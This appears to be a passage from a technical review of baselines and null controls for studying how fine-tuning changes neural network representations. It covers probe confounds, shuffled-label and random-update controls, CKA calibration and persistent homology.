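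Subgroup size also matters because Rair and colleagues used 40 bins for every subgroup. If lens values were evenly spread, each bin would hold about 42 tweets in the unanimous subgroup and 28 in the most disputed one, and neighbouring bins would share about 10 and 6 tweets respectively. Fewer shared tweets mean fewer edges, so a smaller subgroup is more likely to break into small components just because it has fewer tweets. That would raise purity among the disputed tweets and narrow the gap that Rair and colleagues found. But HDBSCAN may find more tiny clusters in fuller bins, so the net effect is uncertain.

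Resampling would solve both problems. Each subgroup is large enough to supply 600 tweets, 270 of them offensive. A study could draw that many from each subgroup, build the graphs for both models, and repeat this a hundred times. Any remaining difference between subgroups could not come from their size or class ratio.

### Length, vocabulary and random labels

Subgroups can differ in ways that have little to do with the property under study. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) looked for a direction that separates reasoning problems from factual questions in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and tested whether it remained after reinforcement learning. The first version of the experiment compared competition mathematics problems with short trivia questions. The two groups separated cleanly in a PCA plot, but a classifier given only the prompt's length could distinguish them with 96.5%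 accuracy.

Nabi then paired each problem with a question of almost the same length, which left only 20 examples. The final version drew on four datasets and matched the groups within length bands of ten tokens (words or parts of words), which left 200 examples of each kind. The control classifiers gave these results:

| Classifier | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt length only | 64.8% | 0.66 |
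| Vocabulary only | 96.0% | 0.99 |
| Best single direction in the model | 99.8% | 1.00 |
| Full probe with shuffled labels | 48.8% | 0.48 |

Length matching worked fairly well, but vocabulary remained a serious problem. The vocabulary classifier used TF-IDF, a word count that gives more weight to rare words. It made about 16 errors on the 400 prompts, compared with one for the model's internal direction. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of internal information only to the extent that it beats the strongest baseline of this kind. By that standard, only the direction's margin of less than four percentage points counts as evidence. Nabi accepts this limitation and claims only that the direction separates these two groups of tasks.

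The shuffled-label control shows that the probe can't reach high accuracy on new examples when the labels are arbitrary. The control can't detect a length or vocabulary effect, because shuffling the labels also breaks their link to length and vocabulary.

After reinforcement learning, a probe could still separate the groups almost perfectly, but along a different direction. The cosine between the old and new directions, which is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are at right angles, averaged 0.45 across layers. Both models read the same prompts, so prompt length and vocabulary cannot have caused this change by themselves. They still affect how the change can be interpreted, because the direction that moved may largely distinguish mathematical words from trivia words.

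Nabi did not measure unrelated directions, so it is also unclear whether this direction moved more than any other. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) measured unrelated directions in four models fine-tuned on the written reasoning of a stronger model. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 30–35 degrees, and 38 directions based on irrelevant labels, such as whether the prompt began with "How", rotated by roughly the same amount. The direction for prompt length rotated more than the safety direction in all four models.

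Tsatsos's results are also a reason to double-check Nabi's. In a preliminary run with models trained only by reinforcement learning, the representations barely changed, with an average cosine of at least 0.9998 between the two models' vectors for the same prompt. Nabi's average for the final layer was 0.49. Both results could be right, because the models and training runs differ. But Nabi used a custom implementation of the base model and a checkpoint that someone else had trained, and a mismatch between the two could account for part of the shift.

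Matching is only one way to control for text features:

- **Removing length from the representations.** *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) subtracted the part of each coordinate that prompt length predicts. The probe's AUROC fell only from 0.881 to 0.842, against 0.657 for length alone. This keeps all the data, but removes only linear effects.
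- **Choosing prompts with misleading words.** *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested whether probes could tell which capabilities a request needs. On 220 requests with misleading wording, accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 94% to 60%, while a word-count classifier fell from 83% to 39%. The probe relied partly on wording, but its lead doubled.

A probe's lead over a text classifier on one dataset may not hold on another. Tsatsos's probes beat the best text classifier by 0.15–0.20 AUROC on prompts that use alarming words both innocently and harmfully, such as killing a Python process and killing a person. On a second set, the lead ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, had already found that simple word-count classifiers nearly matched probes at detecting malicious prompts.

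Rair and colleagues leave open whether their components reflect meaningful features or unintended ones, and they do not report controlling for length or vocabulary. Running Mapper on TF-IDF vectors of the same tweets would show how much label purity the words alone produce. Repeating the before-and-after comparison on tweets without swear words would test whether fine-tuning did more than group together the tweets that contain them.

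## Random baselines and what each one rules out

A "random baseline" can mean a random viewing direction, randomly reassigned labels, or noise added to a model's weights, among other things. Beating each one rules out a different explanation, so a result can easily beat one baseline and still not beat the one that matters for its claim.

| Baseline | What changes at random | What stays the same | Explanation it can rule out |
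|---|---|---|---|
| Random lens | The direction from which a method views the points | Both models, all inputs and labels | The result depends on one chosen direction |
| Shuffled labels | Which label goes with which input | The representations and the class ratio | Arbitrary labels would fit the structure as well |
| Permuted coordinates | The order of the coordinates, separately for each group of inputs | The distances within each group | Any set of separate clusters would score as high |
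| Random local bases | The axes that describe each cluster | The clusters and the links between them | Arbitrary axes would give the same values |
| Permuted input pairing | Which input in one model goes with which in the other | Both point clouds | Two unrelated clouds of this size and dimension would score as high |
| Equal-sized random update | The direction of the weight change | Its size and the base model | The size of the update explains the change |
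| Fine-tuning on random labels | The training labels | The base model, inputs and training procedure | Any training on these inputs would produce the change |
| New training seeds | The order of the data and the starting values of new weights | The data and the training procedure | The change is peculiar to one run |

The tests up to and including permuted pairing repeat only the analysis, without changing either model. The last three create new models, so they can show what a different update or training run would have done. Some methods have their own baselines, such as shuffling the order of checkpoints, comparing two identical models, or analysing an untrained network.

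### Shuffled labels

*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) used the same shuffled-label control as Nabi to test probes that classify the evidence given to a language model into three states. Accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 across 13 models with real labels but averaged 0.332 with shuffled labels, about chance for three classes.

Four of the 13 models are successive versions of OLMo-2-1B. Probe accuracy was 0.75 for the base model, 0.77 after each of two stages of fine-tuning, and 0.78 for the final version. With shuffled labels, accuracy was about 0.33 for every version. This control shows that every version represents something about the evidence. Determining whether fine-tuning caused the three-point rise would also require knowing how much accuracy varies between test samples and between training runs.

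Shuffling would also give an exact chance level for the Mapper graphs of offensive tweets. A study could keep both graphs fixed, shuffle the tweets' labels within each level of annotator agreement, and count the pure components again. Because the components keep their real sizes, the new counts would show how much of the rise in purity comes from changes in component size.

Shuffled labels are too weak a baseline for some geometric claims. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) tests models on a game in which each nonsense word has a correct answer, "left" or "right". Occasionally, all the correct answers reverse without warning. A model that infers the reversal from one mistake can answer correctly for words it has not yet seen under the new rule.

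Zeng and Wang sorted the models' internal states into eight conditions, one for each combination of rule, response and reward. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any eight tight clusters into any two groups of four. A probe would therefore score higher than one trained on shuffled labels even if the clusters lay in random places. Zeng and Wang used a parallelism score to test whether the step from one rule to the other points in the same direction for every combination of response and reward.

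The null for this score shuffles the coordinate order separately in each condition. This preserves the distances within each cluster, but the steps between clusters no longer share a direction. The score uses the best of 24 ways to pair the conditions, which raises it even by chance, so the null repeats that search. The shuffle also destroys everything else the conditions have in common, so beating the null is a fairly weak test.

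They used a third kind of shuffle to test whether fine-tuning changed the models' geometry. They shuffled which sessions belonged to the base models and which to the fine-tuned ones, then recomputed the difference. Training on sequences of the game raised the parallelism score from 0.481 to 0.638, clearly more than the shuffle would produce by chance. The share of sessions with rapid inference also rose, from 16.2% to 76.1%. The shuffle test accounts for variation between sessions but not between training runs.

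### Random lenses and random axes

The random lenses that Rair and colleagues used support the robustness of their result, but they are not a null, because they don't remove the effect being tested. Each random lens is still applied to the fine-tuned model with the real labels. If training did separate the classes, many random directions should show the separation.

Finding the same improvement under 100 random lenses doesn't show how much improvement to expect from shuffled labels or a random update of equal size. The spread over random lenses is a null for the narrower claim that one particular lens is special. For example, if the improvement along the line between the class averages were much larger than along 95 of 100 random directions, that would support a claim about that line.

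A random basis can be a more destructive control. In *A Gauge Theory of Superposition*, Javidnia (2026) studied whether one set of directions can describe a whole layer of the language model Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. He grouped the representations of 200,000 tokens into 128 clusters and described each cluster by its own 32 leading principal components. He compared two ways of translating between neighbouring clusters' coordinates, one fitted to data from both clusters and one computed from the components alone. The shearing score measures how much the two translations disagree between one pair of neighbouring clusters. The holonomy score measures what these disagreements add up to around a closed loop of clusters. It is 0 if they cancel and about 1 for a random rotation.

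Javidnia then replaced each cluster's components with random directions but kept the clusters and links. Average holonomy rose from 0.554 to 1.002 and median shearing from 0.206 to 0.644. The original values therefore depend on directions fitted to the data.

The study's main claim, though, is that the disagreements around a loop don't cancel, so no single set of directions fits everywhere. Random axes can't test this claim because they push the score further from zero. Testing it requires a null in which the disagreements cancel by construction, to show how far sampling noise alone raises the score.

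### Permuted pairing and calibrated similarity

Similarity scores have a different problem, which is that unrelated representations can score well above zero. CKA compares two models' representations of the same n inputs. If both sets consist of independent random vectors in d dimensions, with variance spread evenly, CKA comes out at about

d / (n + d)

The CKA between unrelated sets of random 1,024-dimensional vectors is 0.25 with all 3,057 test tweets, but 0.54 with only the 856 most disputed ones. Computing CKA separately for each subgroup could therefore make the models seem to agree more on disputed tweets just because there are fewer of them. Real representations usually concentrate their variance in fewer directions, which lowers these figures, but they still depend on sample size.

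Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for this by shuffling the pairing of inputs:

1. Compute the similarity score with the correct pairing, s_obs.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs in one model, so that each input is paired with an unrelated one, and compute the score again. Repeat this K times.
3. Sort all K + 1 scores and take the one at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up, as the threshold τ. With K = 200 and α = 0.05, this is the 191st of 201.
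4. Rescale the original score:

s_cal = max( (s_obs − τ) / (s_max − τ), 0 )

Here s_max is the highest possible score, which is 1 for CKA. The calibrated score is 0 for any raw score at or below the threshold and 1 for a perfect match. If τ is 0.55, for example, a raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.11. To get a p-value, the method counts the shuffled scores at least as high as s_obs, adds one, and divides the result by K + 1.

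Searching through layers inflates scores further. Many studies compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances of a high score. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by applying the same shuffle to all layers, taking the best match each time, and calibrating the reported score against those maxima. In simulations with unrelated data, calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still gave inflated scores.

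They applied the method to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the proposal that models' representations converge as they become more capable, even between vision and language models. They compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with matching text. After calibration, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes similarity, which measures how well one cloud of points can be rotated onto the other, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39.

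For the overlap between each input's ten nearest neighbours in the two models, however, the correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. Chance overlap is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours and n inputs, here about 1%, regardless of how many dimensions the models have. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) accepts the calibration but disputes part of the conclusion. It points out that the nearest-neighbour measure is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities, so the comparison changes two things at once. The paper adds a global measure that ignores distances. This measure compares two models by finding each one's minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the points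 with the least total length, and counting the links the two trees share.

This global agreement also remained after calibration and generally increased with capability. When You and colleagues gave a shared link full weight only if its relative length matched in both models, agreement weakened at both scales. This is mildly encouraging for studies of topology because it suggests that the connections between points are more stable across models than the distances between them.

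The calibration assumes that inputs are interchangeable when the models are unrelated. When inputs come in groups, such as words from the same document, Gröger and colleagues advise using only shuffles that preserve the grouping.

### Why "no similarity" does not test "no change"

Permuted pairing works well for two models trained separately, because they could in principle have nothing in common. But a fine-tuned model starts as a copy of its base, so it nearly always resembles the base far more than chance would predict.

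Suppose two fine-tuned versions of a model have raw CKA scores of 0.95 and 0.75 with the base model, and the threshold is 0.55. Their calibrated scores are 0.89 and 0.44. If both models score higher than all 200 shuffles, they have the same p-value, 1/201. Each is "significantly similar" to the base model, although the second has changed much more. The test rejects the hypothesis that the fine-tuned models are unrelated to the base model, which was already implausible because they were trained from it. It doesn't show whether either change is larger than usual.

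Testing whether fine-tuning changed anything at all is not useful, since even a CKA of 0.999 means something changed. Researchers need a measure of ordinary change. They can fine-tune again with other seeds, train on uninformative labels, or apply a random update of the same size, then check whether the change under study differs from the changes these produce.

### Random updates of the same size

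An equal-sized random update takes the least compute of these baselines because it needs no training. The Earth-observation study *Reuse or Relearn?* shows in detail how the test works.

The study describes each weight matrix by its singular directions, ordered by how strongly the matrix amplifies them, and keeps the top 32 on the input side and the top 32 on the output side. If the columns of U are the base model's directions on one side and those of U′ are the fine-tuned model's, their overlap is

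‖UᵀU′‖² / 32

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The final score averages the two sides. It is 1 if fine-tuning preserved both sets, even if it rotated or reordered the directions within each set. Two unrelated sets of 32 directions in a 1,024-dimensional space would score about 0.03.

For the null, the researchers replaced each update ΔW with a matrix G of independent random numbers, rescaled to the same overall size:

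ΔW_random = G · ‖ΔW‖ / ‖G‖

The random baseline is the average of 20 random draws, which varied by less than 0.01. The seven models had been fine-tuned to identify crops from series of satellite measurements. The table shows the overlap with the base model separately for attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the input, and MLP layers, which process each position on its own.

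| Model | Attention, fine-tuned | Attention, random | MLP, fine-tuned | MLP, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROMA | 0.116 | 0.504 | 0.074 | 0.698 |
| DOFA | 0.188 | 0.636 | 0.182 | 0.755 |
| Prithvi-2 | 0.327 | 0.822 | 0.175 | 0.770 |
| SSL4EO-MAE | 0.437 | 0.721 | 0.310 | 0.695 |
| AnySat | 0.217 | 0.517 | 0.224 | 0.474 |
| Tessera | 0.716 | 0.871 | 0.836 | 0.954 |
| Presto | 0.715 | 0.595 | 0.759 | 0.703 |
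| Mean | 0.388 | 0.667 | 0.366 | 0.721 |

In six of the seven models, random updates left the main directions more intact than real fine-tuning did, usually by a wide margin.

Presto is the exception. The paper attributes this to the size of Presto's matrices, which are only 128 wide, so 32 directions cover a quarter of the space. That raises the overlap expected by chance to about 0.25, but for real and random updates alike, so it doesn't obviously explain why their order reversed. Tessera, which the paper also describes as 128 wide, followed the general pattern. Undertraining may also have contributed. At higher learning rates, Presto's accuracy kept improving while its overlap fell, so the exception might disappear with better training.

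Real updates are also more concentrated than random ones. The study measures the effective number of directions in an update as a fraction of the maximum. Real updates averaged 0.612 in attention layers and 0.687 in MLP layers, compared with 0.876 and 0.968 for random ones. In a 1,024-by-1,024 matrix, a random update's strongest direction accounts for only about a sixteenth of its overall size (2/√1,024). A real update can put far more into a few directions, which makes it easier to disturb the base model's main directions. The random baseline rules out size as the explanation, but concentration could still account for much of the gap. Keeping the real update's singular values and randomising only its directions would test that.

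Everything above concerns weights rather than representations. The researchers also used CKA to compare image representations before and after fine-tuning on a different task, detecting marine pollution. Overlap in the weights correlated with CKA at 0.92, though across only five models. A study of representations could apply the null more directly by running its inputs through the randomly updated model and repeating the whole analysis, including any Mapper graphs. It should also report that model's accuracy, because a random update of the same size nearly destroyed a model's ability to solve mathematics problems in Altaf's experiment, and a broken model's representations may be disorganised in ways that a working model's aren't.

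The same control is useful for deliberate edits to a model. *DV-Lens* (2026) tested weight edits targeting particular concepts and matched each one with a random edit of nearly the same size, applied to weight columns of similar length. The targeted edits succeeded 30.82% of the time on average, and the random ones 3.13%. The paper cautions that, with only one random draw per edit, it has no estimate of how much the 27.69-point difference would vary with other draws.

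### Fine-tuning on random labels

Fine-tuning on random labels resembles real training more closely than a random update does, because the model sees the same inputs and goes through the same procedure, but the labels contain nothing to learn. Goerttler and Obermayer (2022), in *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations*, used this method on small image classifiers and found that less informative labels produced larger changes.

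They first trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes numbered 0 to 9. They then fine-tuned them on 5,000 other photographs from the same collection, replacing each label y with

y_d = (y + Y) mod 10

where Y is a random whole number from 0 to d. With d = 0 the labels are correct, and with d = 9 they are completely random. They repeated each run with five seeds and used CKA to measure how far each layer's representations moved.

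With correct labels, the early layers hardly changed. The more random the labels were, the more the representations changed, and the same happened with photographs of house numbers. After fine-tuning on completely random labels, the representations were closer to those of the network before any training than to those of the pre-trained network. Goerttler and Obermayer conclude that the networks unlearned structure that no longer helped. When they trained networks from scratch, noisier labels instead changed the representations less.

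Another control shifted every label by the same amount, so that all pictures of one class received the number of another. The network had to learn new labels for classes it could already tell apart. This changed the early layers more than the correct labels did, but far less than random labels did. A large change in representations therefore doesn't show that a model has learned something useful, and it may even mean that the model has lost something.

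These were small networks from 2022, and the comparison doesn't control for the size of the weight updates. Random labels keep the error high for longer, which probably moves the weights further. Comparing each run with a random update of the same size would help separate the effect of the labels from the effect of update size.

*Represented but misread* (2026) found something similar in language models. It fine-tuned models to tell AI-written from human-written news, then had them judge 300 chats. Fine-tuning on random labels also reorganised the representations at the position where the model gives its answer, but it barely changed the answers. With correct labels, the models' answers to the chats correlated with the score of a probe trained on news at 0.68, averaged over three seeds, which was 0.63 higher than with random labels. The paper concludes that the answers depended on which readout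 the model had learned rather than on how much the representations at that position had changed.

Random labels can also show that a particular kind of structure depends on learning. In *Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent* (2025), after BERT learned to classify the relation between pairs of concepts, a UMAP plot showed clusters for the three types of relation. After training on randomly permuted labels, accuracy stayed near one third and the plot showed no clusters. So, at least in this setting, fine-tuning and UMAP don't produce such clusters by themselves. This is compatible with the results on images, since a cloud of points can change a lot without splitting into clusters.

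A study that uses this control should measure the structure on inputs the model did not train on. Goerttler and Obermayer's networks memorised random labels almost as well as real ones, given enough training. A model that has memorised arbitrary labels could easily group its training examples by those labels, and a Mapper graph of them would then show pure components that reflect nothing about the texts.

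How researchers randomise the labels also affects what a control can rule out. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) trained models on a teacher model's choices between two candidate words. One control shuffles the teacher's choices across prompts, which breaks their link to the prompts but can change how often each word appears as the answer. A stricter control reverses the teacher's choice on half of the prompts while keeping the same set of chosen words and the same prompt difficulty. If a gain appears against the simple shuffle but not against the stricter control, it could come from word frequency. For the offensive tweets, a comparable control would shuffle labels only among tweets of similar length, topic and vocabulary.

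### Repeating the training

Even with the right labels, a single fine-tuning run can't show which changes depend on the random seed. The seed determines the order of the training examples and the starting weights of any new part, such as a classifier. If two models fine-tuned with different seeds differ from each other about as much as either differs from the base model, much of the measured change is arbitrary, even if both perform equally well.

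Repeating only the analysis doesn't address this. Javidnia ran the later stages of his analysis with five seeds, and average holonomy stayed between 0.545 and 0.558, so the calculation is reproducible. But every run used the same trained model, activations and clusters. *Reuse or Relearn?* used 20 random updates but only one real fine-tuning run for each model. Its general conclusion is still fairly safe because the results agree across six models, but its figures for any single model could change with another seed.

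A stronger design would train several models on real labels and several on random labels, then compare the two groups. To get a p-value, a researcher can reassign the runs to the two groups in every possible way and count how often the difference is at least as large as the real one. The number of runs limits what this can show:

| Runs in each group | Possible groupings | Smallest one-sided p-value |
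|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 5% |
| 4 | 70 | 1.4% |
| 5 | 252 | 0.4% |

Repeating the training is practical for a classifier like the one Rair and colleagues studied, because each run is short. With a commercial language model, outsiders usually have one base model and one fine-tuned model and can't repeat the training. If the weights are public, they can still use a random update of the same size as a baseline, but any conclusion applies only to that pair of models, not to the fine-tuning method in general.

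## Persistent homology: measuring topology without choosing a projection

Persistent homology finds the connected pieces and loops in a point cloud using only the distances between points. It needs no axes, lens or bins, and it covers every distance threshold instead of one, which removes most of the choices that can distort a Mapper graph. The result still depends on those distances, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, a few hundred points can all be nearly the same distance apart.

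### Pieces and loops in a square

The usual construction is the Vietoris–Rips complex. For a distance ε, it has an edge between any two points at most ε apart and a filled triangle wherever all three sides are present. As ε grows from zero, connected pieces (H0 features) and loops (H1 features) appear and disappear. The method records the value of ε at which each feature appears (its birth) and disappears (its death).

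Take four points at the corners of a square with side 1:

- While ε is below 1, there are four separate pieces.
- At ε = 1, the four sides appear. The pieces merge into one, so three of them die, and the sides enclose a loop, which is born.
- At ε = √2, or about 1.41, the diagonals appear. Every triangle now has all its sides, so the square fills in and the loop dies.

The loop's persistence is the difference between its death and its birth, here 0.41. A persistence diagram plots each feature as a point, with birth on the horizontal axis and death on the vertical axis. Features near the diagonal die soon after birth, and researchers usually treat them as noise. (Some papers grow a ball around each point and record its radius, which halves all these numbers.)

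| Change to the square | Loop born | Loop dies | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.41 | 0.41 |
| Rotated or shifted | 1 | 1.41 | 0.41 |
| Stretched to 1 by 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.56 | 0.36 |
| Doubled in size | 2 | 2.83 | 0.83 |
| Fifth point added at the centre | No loop | No loop | – |

Rotating or shifting a point cloud doesn't change its persistent homology, though it does change the output of many Mapper lenses. Persistent homology still depends on the cloud's size, so researchers need to rescale clouds before comparing them.

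The fifth point removes the loop because it is only 0.71 from each corner. The triangles between the centre and the sides therefore fill in as soon as the sides appear at ε = 1. Świder (2024), in *Characterization of topological structures in different neural network architectures*, notes this sensitivity to added points, although removing outliers made little difference in experiments with image classifiers. Świder also advises comparing only clouds with the same number of points.

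The diagram doesn't record which input is where, either. If fine-tuning swapped the positions of the offensive and non-offensive tweets, the diagram would stay the same.

### The distance between two diagrams

To compare two diagrams, a researcher pairs up their features as cheaply as possible. Pairing two features costs the larger of the differences in birth and death. A feature with no good partner can be paired with the diagonal instead, at a cost of half its persistence. The Wasserstein distance of order p combines the costs:

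W_p = min (Σ cost_j^p)^(1/p)

where the minimum is over all possible pairings. For the square and the stretched square, the births differ by 0.2 and the deaths by 0.15, so the distance between their loop diagrams is 0.2. For the square and its doubled copy, it is cheaper to pair both loops with the diagonal. The distance of order 2 is then 0.46, even though the shape hasn't changed.

Persistent homology has a stability guarantee that t-SNE lacks. *TopoTuner* (Erol, Hariprashad and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of it for comparing a matrix before and after fine-tuning. If no distance between two points changes by more than η, the features can be paired so that no birth or death moves by more than η. A tiny change to the distances therefore can't create or destroy a prominent loop. The guarantee is weaker for the Wasserstein distance, because small changes in many features add up. For the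 order-2 Wasserstein distance with N features, the bound is √N times η, or about 15η for 238 loops.

### Four language models during fine-tuning

*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct application to fine-tuning. It covers TinyLlama-1.1B, Gemma-3-1B, Phi-3-mini (3.8B parameters) and Mistral-7B. Phi-3-mini had already been trained to follow instructions, while the other three had only been trained to predict text.

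They fine-tuned each model towards three objectives using HH-RLHF, a dataset of paired assistant answers labelled with human preferences. The models learned to imitate the preferred answers from the helpfulness data, the harmlessness data or a mixture of the two. Training used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small added update. The two smallest models trained for 300 steps and the others for 400. The researchers saved widely spaced checkpoints, plus one every 5 steps up to step 50.

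At each checkpoint they ran 750 prompts, 250 each of helpful, harmful and benign requests, and recorded the last token's representation at five layers. At each layer, the 250 points from each kind of prompt formed one cloud. They drew 64 subsamples of 160 points from each cloud and summarised each subsample's persistence diagram with 41 numbers, such as the count of loops and the average scale at which separate pieces merge.

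Subsampling helps because the computation needed for persistent homology rises steeply with the number of points. But two random subsamples of 160 from the same 250 points share about 102 points on average. Malhotra and colleagues show that treating the 64 subsamples as independent makes p-values far too small, so they averaged across the subsamples before running any tests.

### A burst of change near the start

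Malhotra and colleagues measured how fast the topology changed by calculating the Wasserstein distance between the loop diagrams of consecutive checkpoints, which they call the topological velocity. It rose and then fell within the first 50 steps in all four models. The peak came at step 15 or 20 in Gemma and at step 5 or 10 in Phi-3 and Mistral. They link the earlier peaks to model size, but the four models also come from four different developers.

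Their test for early concentration uses the share of total movement in the first third of the series:

C = (sum of velocities in the first third) / (sum of all velocities)

They compared C with its value after shuffling the order of the checkpoints and recalculating every distance. The observed value was significantly higher in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and objective, with p-values from about 0.001 for Mistral to 0.024 for one Gemma run. The exception was Gemma trained on helpfulness, at p = 0.12.

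The shuffled order is a sensible null model. A path that moves at a steady speed and a random walk with equal steps both make about a third of their movement in the first third, so neither should beat it. But any process that slows down can beat it, including a model that learns quickly at first and then settles.

The researchers also repeated the early part of training with three seeds for TinyLlama, Gemma and Mistral. The seeds changed both the order of the data and the random starting weights of the LoRA update. The velocity followed nearly the same curve each time, so the burst isn't specific to one run.

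### Could the learning rate explain it?

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and many training runs reduce it gradually. If the topology changed in proportion to the learning rate, 56% of the change would occur in the first third of training under a linear decay to zero, and 61% under a cosine decay. The change would therefore look concentrated early in training even without a special early phase.

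Malhotra and colleagues report a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ but don't say whether it changed during training. Decay over the full run is unlikely to explain the burst, because the burst is too short. At step 50 of 300, the learning rate would still be at 83% of its starting value under a linear schedule and 93% under a cosine schedule. At least for Mistral, the checkpoint-order test must also have used the closely spaced checkpoints, because the five widely spaced ones have only 120 possible orders and so can't give a p-value much below 0.8%.

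Two explanations involving the learning-rate schedule remain. A warm-up, in which the learning rate climbs from zero over the first steps, could produce the rise before the peak. If the 50-step series came from separate short runs, a schedule that decayed to zero by step 50 could also produce the fall. According to the paper, the closely spaced series kept the same schedule, which makes the second explanation less likely.

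Repeating one model's training with a constant learning rate would settle the question. It would also help to divide each velocity by the size of the weight change between the same two checkpoints, and to compare the results with random weight updates of that size.

### Do different objectives leave different traces?

Malhotra and colleagues conclude that the three objectives produce distinguishable paths. They measured separation by summing the squared distances between the objectives' 41-number summaries across all checkpoints. With one run per objective, swapping the labels never changes this total, so a permutation test is impossible.

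The test works with three seeds per objective, and it found no separation between the objectives during the early burst (p = 0.998 for TinyLlama, 0.92 for Gemma and 0.93 for Mistral). The researchers take this to mean that the burst is common to all three objectives.

Three p-values that close to 1 are odd, because chance alone would spread them evenly between 0 and 1. One possible reason is that the seed mattered more than the objective. Runs with the same seed start from the same random LoRA weights. Each objective has one run from each seed, so seed effects cancel when the runs are grouped by objective. Random regroupings lack this balance and can look more separated than the real groups. Shuffling the objectives only among runs with the same seed would be fairer and might reveal a difference this test missed.

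The evidence for separation at the end of training comes from one run per objective. In Gemma, the most separated pair of objectives differed by one to two standard deviations on a few loop features. That is a large difference, but these were the features that separated the pair most clearly, and the confidence interval doesn't account for variation between seeds. All three objectives also moved the summaries in much the same direction, with median cosines of 0.79 to 0.94, and harmlessness training usually moved them furthest. The late differences may be real, but a second harmlessness run might differ from the first by as much.

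Persistence entropy measures how evenly a diagram's total persistence is spread over its features. During fine-tuning, the entropy for connected pieces fell in the three models previously trained only to predict text, but rose in Phi-3. Malhotra and colleagues attribute the rise to Phi-3's earlier instruction training. Phi-3 was the only instruction-tuned model in the study, however, so the rise could equally be due to its design or original training data.

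### Topology and behaviour

The three plain text predictors refused about 2–3% of harmful prompts throughout fine-tuning, even as their topology changed. Phi-3's refusal rate rose to between 8% and 40%, depending on the objective. Malhotra and colleagues see this as evidence that topology can reveal changes that coarse measures of behaviour miss.

The refusal test used only 60 prompts, so 2–3% is one or two refusals, and a modest change would be hard to detect. The models' next-token probabilities, a finer measure, did shift during fine-tuning, and they shifted fastest at around the same time as the topology. The topological peak came one checkpoint earlier in five of the nine runs compared and at the same checkpoint in the other four. That lead is only five steps, the smallest the checkpoints can show, and the runs for each model share a starting point, so this is weak evidence that topology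 changes first.

None of this tests whether the topology affects behaviour. Intervening to find out would be difficult, because removing a loop from a cloud of 250 prompts would probably change many other things too.

### What simpler measures already show

As controls, Malhotra and colleagues tracked the movement of each cloud's average, its total variance and the average distance between its points. All three measures also showed the early burst, so persistent homology isn't needed to find it.

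Topological velocity may add information about the later steps. In Gemma, the movement of the average and the change in variance fell to their floor by about step 35, while the topological velocity stayed higher. The researchers interpret this as continuing reorganisation. It could also come from noise, since the Wasserstein distance adds up small movements in hundreds of short-lived loops. Comparing diagrams from different subsamples of a single checkpoint would show roughly how large the distance is when the model hasn't changed.

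Their comparison with random data strengthens this concern. A cloud of 160 points from a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction had about 238 loops, though the distribution has none. Its persistence entropy for connected pieces was about 5.07, which is roughly the maximum for 160 points (the natural logarithm of 159) and means that each piece joins the rest at almost the same distance. The fine-tuned models had values close to this. The fall in the three text predictors and the rise in Phi-3 are therefore changes in a measure that barely separates a language model from random noise.

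Malhotra and colleagues accept that each summary is not very informative on its own, so they rely instead on how all 41 change together. A stricter control would be to generate Gaussian clouds with the same covariance as the real cloud at each checkpoint, much as Topaz did for the basketball players, and calculate the same 41 numbers for them. Any change that also appeared in those clouds would come from variances and correlations, which are easier to measure directly.

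### Too many dimensions and too few points

In *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023) show how noise hides a loop as the number of dimensions grows. They placed points on a circle of radius 1 and added random noise to every coordinate. The next table gives the typical distance between two noisy points that started at the same position or on opposite sides of the circle, calculated for noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 per coordinate. Without noise, these distances would be 0 and 2.

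| Dimensions | Same place on the circle | Opposite sides | Effect of more noise on the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.1 | Dies earlier, as points stray into the middle |
| 20 | 1.6 | 2.5 | Born later |
| 50 | 2.5 | 3.2 | Born and dies later, and disappears among false loops |

At this noise level, persistent homology did not find the circle in more than about 30 dimensions. In 1,024 dimensions, the two distances would be 11.3 and 11.5.

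The noise adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. t-SNE still drew the circle in 50 dimensions because it ignores such a constant, but the constant does affect persistent homology. Adding 100 to the squared distances in the four-point square moves the loop's birth to 10.05 and its death to 10.10, so its persistence falls from 0.41 to 0.05.

Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues (2024) prove a general version for a fixed number of points and a growing number of dimensions. The diagram of the noisy data moves further and further from the true one, while its loops stay within a limited distance of the diagonal. Adding dimensions therefore raises a real loop's birth and death values without making the loop more prominent. *Topological Data Analysis of Neural Network Layer Representations* (2022) found in a small experiment on a neural network that noise made the shape of the data hard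 to recover in the deeper layers.

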